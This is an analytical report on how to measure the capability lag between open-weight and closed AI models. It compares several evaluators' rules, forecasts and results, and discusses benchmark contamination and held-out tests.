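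For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the choice between these two methods made little difference. CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older, and CAISI's trend lines were also roughly eight months apart. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't an independent check on the tests because both figures come from the same test results.

### Looking back and looking ahead

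All these rules measure a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier had the abilities that open-weight models have now. A security team that has just watched a closed model gain a new hacking skill wants to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will be before an open-weight model has the same skill. The backward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's pace, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the followers' pace, so the two are equal if both groups advance at the same steady pace.

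Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR and finds open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That lag is the time since closed models were at the open-weight models' current level. On Mozilla's fit, the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed doubling time, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Open-weight models would need only about 3.1 months (0.8 × 3.9) to reach the closed models' current level. Mozilla's summary that open models get there "four months later" therefore overstates the wait implied by its own growth rates.

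If both rates held, the lag would also shrink by about 0.4 months every month and reach zero in less than a year. The same page says the gap "resets every release cycle", which is a good reason not to believe this projection. Any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere, so the fit alone gives no reason to think the models' scores will be equal at that point.

Forward-looking lags are hard to observe because many have not ended yet. A threshold that a closed model crossed three months ago can enter the data only with a lag of three months or less. If its true lag is nine months, it is missing. Grouping completed lags by when the closed model crossed the threshold therefore makes recent lags look short, regardless of the actual trend. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored and have methods that use them as lower bounds. The simpler remedy is to date each lag by when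 the open-weight model caught up. Every lag that ends on a given day is complete, so the analyst can compare one year fairly with another, but the result describes gaps that opened months earlier.

Bogaart and colleagues reported Claude Fable 5.2's record score on 11 November, and on 3 December Raschka still had no open-weight model near it, so the lag at that level was at least 22 days. When AISI treats its own lag as preparation time for defenders, it uses a measurement of past gaps to predict future ones.

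Even a correct forecast of release dates would leave out the time people take to act on a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of withholding open-weight releases, distinguishes among the lag between releases, the time users need to switch models, and the arrival of an actual attack or defence. A firm has to test a new model and connect it to its systems, and an attacker has to build tools around it.

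The lag can also be measured from documented uses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in software vulnerability research, records when systems of each type first reached a given level in finding and confirming flaws. Open-weight models reached that level within 10 to 14 months of the first system, compared with a lag of about eight months on benchmarks. *SoK* gives its delays as upper bounds, since an open-weight model may have been able to do the work for some time before anyone tried it and published the result.

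### The same scores under five rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule alone. Three closed models and two open-weight models come out over ten months:

| Month | Closed model | Open-weight model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | – | 100 |
| 4 | B | – | 110 |
| 6 | – | X | 99 |
| 8 | C | – | 120 |
| 10 | – | Y | 109 |

Suppose a one-point difference is well within the error and a ten-point difference is not. How far behind is the best open-weight model when Y comes out?

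Under Raschka's rule, the lag is six months, because B, the first closed model to score at least 109, arrived in month 4. Under Epoch AI's day-by-day rule, the lag is two months, because Y and B are level and the frontier was not significantly better than Y until C arrived in month 8. Both rules compare Y with B, but Raschka measures the lag from when B arrived, while Epoch AI measures it from when B lost the lead.

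Suppose we set thresholds every five points, starting at 100. Model A was the first closed model to reach 100, in month 0, and B was the first to reach 105, in month 4. Y was the first open-weight model to reach both, in month 10, so the lags are ten months and six, with an average of eight. Closed models have also reached 110, 115 and 120, but no open-weight model has, so those lags can't be measured yet. Trend lines give a lag of 6.4 months, because both groups gain 2.5 points a month and the open-weight line is 16 points lower.

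| Rule | Lag in month 10 | Lag in month 11, with no new release |
|---|---|---|
| Day by day, ties count as caught up | 2 months | 3 months |
| First closed model with an equal or higher score | 6 months | 7 months |
| Matched pair (Y with B) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Trend lines | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Completed thresholds, averaged | 8 months | 8 months |

Now suppose Y had scored 111 instead of 109. The first closed model with an equal or higher score would then be C instead of B, and the lag would fall from six months to two. On the trend lines it would fall only from 6.4 months to 5.6, and under the day-by-day rule it would stay at two. Rules without an allowance for ties are the most sensitive to small errors in a score. The day-by-day rule gives the shortest lag here because it resolves every near-tie in the follower's favour.

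Averaging over many days or models will reduce these differences but won't remove them. In Epoch AI's data, the treatment of ties accounted for the whole difference between a four-month lag and a six-month lag. When two evaluators publish lags that differ by two months, it makes sense to compare their rules before looking for an explanation in the models.

### A projected date and its outcome

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolates the trend in the lag itself. Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, published a chart on 22 June 2026 showing how much earlier the closed frontier had reached the level of the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December 2026.

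Dborin offered the date half in jest, because a second chart in the same post suggested a different conclusion. For that chart, he repeated the calculation for 18 data sets from Artificial Analysis and averaged the lags. The average stayed almost flat for the entire period, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to a month or two, while on most of the other data sets it had grown moderately.

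The two charts can both be right, because the lag of an average score is not the average of the lags. Suppose open-weight models are 10 points behind on each of two tests. On the coding test the frontier gains 10 points a month, so the lag is one month. On the knowledge test it gains 1 point a month, so the lag is ten months. The average of the two lags is 5.5 months. But if the scores are averaged first, the gap is still 10 points and the frontier gains 5.5 points a month, so the lag is only 1.8 months. A composite index follows whichever test is moving fastest. According to Dborin, much of the models' total improvement had been in coding, where open-weight models had also caught up most. That should have counted against the straight line, since a lag that has fallen from 15 months to one or two cannot fall by another 13.

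On 3 December, Raschka published his count, in which the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, so the figure of zero was wrong by about three months. The comparison is slightly loose because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis had revised several times in between. But open-weight models had not reached parity on the Intelligence Index either, before or after its October revision.

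Raschka's lag of 93 days that day was closer to Dborin's flat average of just under five months than to zero, but this does not confirm the flat average. Raschka measured the lag on a composite score, while Dborin averaged separate lags. The choice of date also helped the flat average. If the forecast had been for 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Raschka's figure would have been 64 days, which is closer to zero than to five months.

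The lags at release on Raschka's single scale are a better guide to the trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in mid-2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026. These are only four releases, all among the strongest open-weight models of their time, but they show no steady decline in the lag.

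## How far behind are follow-on models, and behind which frontier?

Estimates of general capability published since October 2025 put the leading open-weight models two to eight months behind the best publicly available closed models. Most come from evaluators already described. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) added another by applying a single version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to models of every date, which avoids the breaks between versions.

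| Published | Source | Models | Scale | Rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Averaged over score levels, ties count | 3.5 months (published as 3) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | ECI | Day by day, ties count | 4 months (6 if ties do not count) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI's IRT scale | Trend lines | About 8 months |
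| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Intelligence Index 4.1 | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | CAISI's IRT scale | Matched pair | 6 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Average of four agentic benchmarks | Time taken to pass an early model of the era | 4.8 months; 6 months |
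| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed | METR time horizons | Trend lines | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Narrower tests in autumn 2026 found lags near the upper end of this range. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

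### Why the estimates differ

Three evaluators compared GLM-5.2 with older models, and their results show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found it level with GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.2 on Cloutier and colleagues' agentic benchmarks and may also have matched a newer model, so their six-month estimate is an upper limit. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are 2.4 points apart, less than a third of the average gap between open-weight and closed models. The evaluators may therefore disagree only slightly about how good GLM-5.2 is, even though their estimates in months differ by a factor of almost two.

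Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in spring 2026 was four months, while CAISI's was eight. Half of that difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. The rest probably comes from the tests and the models. CAISI uses some private tests, on which open-weight models tend to do worse, and its estimate covers one Chinese model, while Epoch AI averaged over whichever open-weight model was leading each day.

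The rise in Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap, from 7 ECI points to 8, is not evidence that the gap widened. Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, which changes the size of a point. For example, OpenAI's o3 is 5.8 points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, but the two models are 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 data.

Cloutier and colleagues report the opposite trend, with open models in each era taking half as long as in the previous one to catch the era's first closed model. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 closed the gap with o1-preview after 8.5 months, and in the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the agentic-era reference, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the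 two eras.

They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, down from 213 days in the first era and 120 in the second. When frontier releases were 213 days apart, matching a follow-on model with the wrong one of two successive releases changed its lag by seven months. The same mistake now changes the lag by less than two months on average, so recent estimates should be less sensitive to near-ties than those for 2023.

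### Which followers and which leaders?

The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented Mozilla's result as a gap between China and the United States, although Mozilla had compared open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed models were American.

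Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, about twice its average for open-weight models behind closed ones up to October 2025. Much of the difference is probably due to Meta, an American company that released some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. Its Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1 on the October 2025 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 125.5 for Qwen2-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released about six weeks earlier.

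Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1) scored slightly higher than the open-weight Kimi K2.5 (148.2). A week later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 (149.9) scored slightly higher than both. These differences are well within the error, but they show that the leading Chinese model need not be open-weight.

Policy reports tend to give wide ranges for China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That range includes every estimate in the table except Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days at release, so it doesn't help readers choose among them. According to the same report, leading Chinese models solve 50% to 56% of tasks on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 5 to 10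 percentage points behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

American open-weight models are a separate group of followers. In a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and two days later Raschka described it and Kimi K3.1 Pro as about three months apart.

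That figure is the difference between their lags behind closed models, not the time between a Chinese open-weight model reaching Ergo's level and Ergo's release. By Raschka's count, the first closed model to match Kimi K3 came out in late April, while no closed model matched Ergo's score until Claude Fable 5 in June. Ergo is therefore stronger than Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI had planned to publish on 27 July. Unless a stronger Chinese open-weight model preceded Kimi K3, the first one at Ergo's level arrived between late July and 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. American open-weight models were thus between four weeks and four months behind Chinese ones at that level.

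Few people can run any of these models at home. Kimi K2, an earlier model in Moonshot AI's series, has about a trillion parameters, which would take up roughly 500 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits each. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, and its later data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which would take up about 18 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a high-end gaming card. It scores 144.9 on the ECI, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3) was already above that level in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. The lag would be longer for a home user if compression made the model worse.

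Mozilla measures the gap for each type of hardware in points instead of time. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best model that runs on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that runs on one graphics processor was 23 points below. A four-month lag between open-weight and closed models therefore doesn't mean that a laptop can run a model as capable as the frontier was four months ago.

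Frontier developers' own cheaper closed models can be about as far behind the frontier as good open-weight models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, scores 156.3 on the ECI. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) had reached that level three months earlier. GPT-5.4 mini (148.7) came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 (150.0) had passed its level.

### Mozilla's fit to time horizons

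Mozilla's 4.4-month lag depends heavily on growth rates that are hard to estimate. This limits how much it supports Epoch AI's figure of four months, though it seems independent because it comes from time horizons instead of benchmark scores. With Mozilla's doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 for open-weight ones, the lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the two doubling times were swapped, the same lag would give a ratio of about 2.2 (2^(4.4/3.9)).

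The growth rates matter even more for forecasts, because over a year the lag changes by 12 × (1 − closed doubling time / open-weight doubling time) months.

| Doubling times | Ratio of task lengths now | Lag now | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 5.5 months, open-weight 3.9 (Mozilla's fit) | 1.7 | 4.4 months | None, with open-weight models slightly ahead |
| Both 4.3 months | 2.0 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
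| Closed 3.9 months, open-weight 5.5 (rates reversed) | 2.2 | 4.4 months | 7.9 months |

The middle row uses the doubling time from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which is 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165 days (5.4 months). Mozilla cites the newer set, but Mozilla's rate for closed models is close to the older result. If METR's newer rate is right for closed models, open-weight models are gaining on them much more slowly than Mozilla's fit implies.

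The open-weight trend may also rest on very few measurements. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, METR had last tested a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The version of Kimi K2 released that month came out more than eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a lag almost twice as long as Mozilla's. This comparison covers only one model, tested with METR's older method.

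METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Mozilla puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. At METR's doubling time, the frontier would have passed 16 hours about two months later, so by September these tasks could no longer measure the newest closed models accurately.

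Mozilla also writes that "under eight hours either model does the job", but a model with a time horizon of eight hours fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure of 4.4 months could still be right as a rough estimate.

### How developers place their own models

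Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with the closed frontier relies mostly on vendors' own test results. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It led on three other benchmarks, including one for web research, but scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI concedes that Kimi K3 still trails in conversational polish.

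The largest difference was in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2. Under the usual Elo formula, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, rather than Moonshot AI's own tests. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). For the broader text ranking, Axios reported only that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. The headline is fair for front-end coding, but Raschka's count of 95 days behind at launch is a better guide to general capability.

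Z.ai made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. The company said that its model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, and that only those two, of the models it tested, were better at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. These findings can both be right, because Epoch AI's scale combines several kinds of test, while Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, which explains why it did best there.

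### Public, restricted and internal models

All the estimates in the table measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low, because leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models. Epoch AI also needs enough public benchmark results to give a model an ECI score. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician appears in its data as an unreleased system dated 8 May 2026, but has no ECI score, so it cannot affect the measured lag.

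Ergo's lag behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview depends heavily on the starting date. Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June. Cloutier and colleagues treat Fable 5 as the public release of Mythos, and assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February. By Raschka's count, Ergo reached Fable 5's level on 1 December. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 when its training ended, Ergo's lag is about nine and a half months from the end of training, seven to eight months from the limited release, and five to six months from the public release.

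| Starting point | Date | Ergo's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed end of Mythos's training | Mid-February 2026 | About 9.5 months |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| Public release of Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days, or just under 6 months |

The right date to measure the lag from depends on the question. A company choosing a model can only use what is on sale, so the public release date is the one that matters. Defenders with early access to a restricted model can start fixing their systems before then, so they have longer to prepare than the public release date suggests. Someone comparing the laboratories' research should try to use the date training ended, although outsiders often have to guess it.

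A comparison between laboratories also has to account for the follower's delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If the frontier developer waits 114 days and the follower waits 14, the follower finished 100 days further behind than the release dates imply. If both wait equally long, the release dates give the right lag. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI spend more time on safety testing than Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which would make open models seem to catch up faster than they do. They reply that long delays are nothing new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. This is a reasonable defence of their claim that catch-up times are falling, but it doesn't show that the lag between release dates equals the lag between laboratories.

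The gap also depends on whether it is measured from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI's data give 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version Epoch scored. Kimi K2.5, which scored just above o3, came out in January 2026, about nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. The announcement date is a less reliable starting point, because the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

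The lag also depends on when the follow-on model is counted as available. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and, according to Axios, planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Raschka's lag of 95 days runs to the publication of the weights, but the lag to the hosted release was about 84 days. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It gave selected security partners access during that time, so their lag was about two weeks shorter than everyone else's. Such delays are short compared with the months that Mythos was unavailable to the public, but they make up a larger share of the total as lags get shorter.

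Even the public frontier can move between the day an evaluator collects data and the day readers see the result. Mozilla used data up to 1 September 2026 and found the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that day. Goodtech's figures from a week later show Kimi K3 six points behind Fable 5.1 on the same version of the index. The gap had probably doubled before Mozilla published its report on 15 September.

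## Do public benchmarks make follow-on models look closer than they are?

Most estimates of the gap rely heavily on public tests, which developers can study and, deliberately or not, train on. Open-weight models usually look closer to the frontier on these tests than on private ones. Inflated public scores probably explain part of the difference, but private tests are also often harder, and few experiments separate the two effects.

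A published score can mislead if the model's training data contained test tasks or their answers, a problem called contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Even without training on the test itself, a developer can train on very similar tasks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. A developer with accurate scores on many tests can also publish only the flattering ones.

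Closed developers can do all of this too, and if they did it equally, much of the effect on the score gap would cancel out. The lag in months could still be too short, because it compares a new follow-on model with an older frontier model. If a test appears in January, a follow-on model trained in September has had far more chance to absorb copies of it than a frontier model trained in February. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches web-scale text collections for exact matches, found that new benchmarks gradually appear in recent collections. In one filtered collection of web pages up to 2022, it flagged 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, as contaminated.

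### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's estimated lag can depend on the tests used. Based on DeepSeek's reported results, CAISI judged the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and committed to the overall suite in advance, so it could not drop tests after seeing the results. It describes two of them as held out and uncontaminated. One is CAISI's own PortBench. The other is a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen. The scores are in per cent:

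| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46 | 63 | – |
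| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 92 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and five behind on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. It is 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

These scores also show how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 by an average of 2.5 points on FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests, but loses by an average of almost 16 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Charts of the two groups would both be accurate, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from them. CAISI illustrates its finding with a chart of tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trails, although its estimate of an eight-month gap uses the whole suite.

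DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, not two. On the company's internal agent tests, the model only approached Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, including a score of 67.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 75.1 for GPT-5.4, according to the newsletter article *The Gap Closes Again*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* took the same report as evidence that the model matched rivals about half a year old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by two to five months, rather than six.

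### Unseen tests or harder tests?

Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by one point on GPQA Diamond and by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2. Contamination may not explain all of that difference, because the held-out tests are also among the hardest in the suite, and gaps in points shrink near the ceiling. The pattern is weaker but still present when the gap is measured in odds. Opus 4.6's odds of success are about 1.1 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on GPQA Diamond, 1.3 times on SWE-bench Verified, 1.9 times on PortBench and 2.0 times on ARC-AGI-2.

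Faulty tasks may explain the small gap on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. If Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve none of the faulty tasks, then Opus 4.6 solved about 94% of the remaining tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 89%. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a sound task would then be roughly twice DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which is similar to the ratio on PortBench.

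Other tests in the benchmark are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. With the stricter tests, the five best agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. A five-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence about which model is better at repairing software.

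GPT-5.4 mini is a useful comparison because it is a small closed model from a frontier developer. It trails Opus 4.6 by 4 points on GPQA Diamond, 6 on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench, and DeepSeek V4 Pro shows much the same pattern. Unless OpenAI inflated its small model's public scores about as much as DeepSeek did, most of this pattern must come from the tests themselves. Large gaps also appear outside the held-out tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from puzzles on an Arizona State University platform and does not list as held out.

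New tests can also reveal wider gaps between closed models that scored similarly on old ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of a benchmark that grades code changes by the standards of open-source maintainers. Grok 4.7 trailed GPT-6 Astra by 6 points on version 1.1 and by 14 on version 2.0. Developers may have tuned some models to the older version, but the gap could also have widened because the new tasks are larger. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

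### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders cannot rerun a private test such as PortBench, look for faulty tasks of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, or judge whether it favours some kinds of model. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed benchmarks can delay overfitting but make it harder to understand why a score changed. CAISI's use of ARC-AGI-2 partly addresses these problems, because a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, controls the puzzles and publishes its own results. CAISI averages the tasks differently, and the foundation's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are both about six points higher than CAISI's, so the gap between the two models is almost the same in both sets of results.

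CAISI also belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The 2026 evaluation contains no such statement, and its design limits the room for bias in several ways. CAISI fixed the suite in advance, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and used the same scaffolds and token budgets for every model. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, which rules out gross errors in running the model. But GPQA Diamond consists of single questions, so matching that score is weak evidence that CAISI's scaffold suited the model on long agentic tasks, where some of the largest gaps appeared.

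Evaluators who commit to a suite in advance must still decide how much each test should count. Across the nine benchmarks, CAISI's equal weighting of domains would give CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight each and PortBench a tenth, so the three tests where DeepSeek V4 Pro does worst would get half the total weight. Someone who needs a model mainly for science and mathematics could reasonably weight the tests differently and find a much shorter lag.

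The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that cost significantly more per token or did significantly worse on public benchmarks. CAISI also left both held-out tests out of the comparison for technical reasons. The comparison therefore cannot establish that DeepSeek V4 Pro is cheaper than American models in general, but the eight-month estimate does not depend on it. The result counts against a simple charge of bias, since CAISI had reported in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

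### Public and private tests compared

A study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It compared when closed and open-weight models first crossed a series of score thresholds, which gave about 110 data points. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

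The authors suspect that open-weight developers train towards public tests or fail to filter them out of their training data. They also consider two other explanations, which would both mean that private tests overstate the gap. The first is that poor hosting lowers some open-weight models' scores. To keep their tasks secret, people who run private tests often use another company's copy of a Chinese model instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty copy can score lower. The second is that some private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles had passed through closed developers' services during testing. Either exposure could have raised closed models' scores and made those models cross thresholds too early.

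CAISI's evaluation avoids much of both problems because CAISI hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and PortBench is an internal test. The 16-point gap on PortBench therefore can't be due to a careless hosting company or to the known leaks from FrontierMath and ARC. These problems may explain some of the difference between public and private tests, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Neither source rules out that private tests measure different abilities from public ones. In the LessWrong analysis, reasoning had the largest gap of any subject, but all three reasoning tests were private. For several public tests, including MMLU and Terminal-Bench, many scores came from developers or other contributors using different settings, while a single evaluator ran most of the private tests. The extra four months could therefore reflect contamination, subject matter, or more generous settings in developers'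 own tests. The October revision of the Artificial Analysis index can't separate these explanations either, because it changed both the kinds of task and the share that is private.

### Direct tests of contamination

The clearest proof of contamination is a model reciting test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open-weight base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if it had not appeared in the model's input and the model reproduced both the whole question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks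 with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GPQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96% | 35% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last after the adjustment. It had copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval, an old set of short programming problems. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them, but it also misses anything a model learned but did not reproduce word for word.

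Contamination varies widely between developers, so no single correction would work for all open-weight models. The results also weaken the case that memorised answers explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's strong public scores. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same family, reproduced nothing from the main GPQA set, which includes GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek could still have introduced test material during post-training.

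Closed models have memorised public tests too. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns, and each model reproduced details of the published fixes. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. For one task, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

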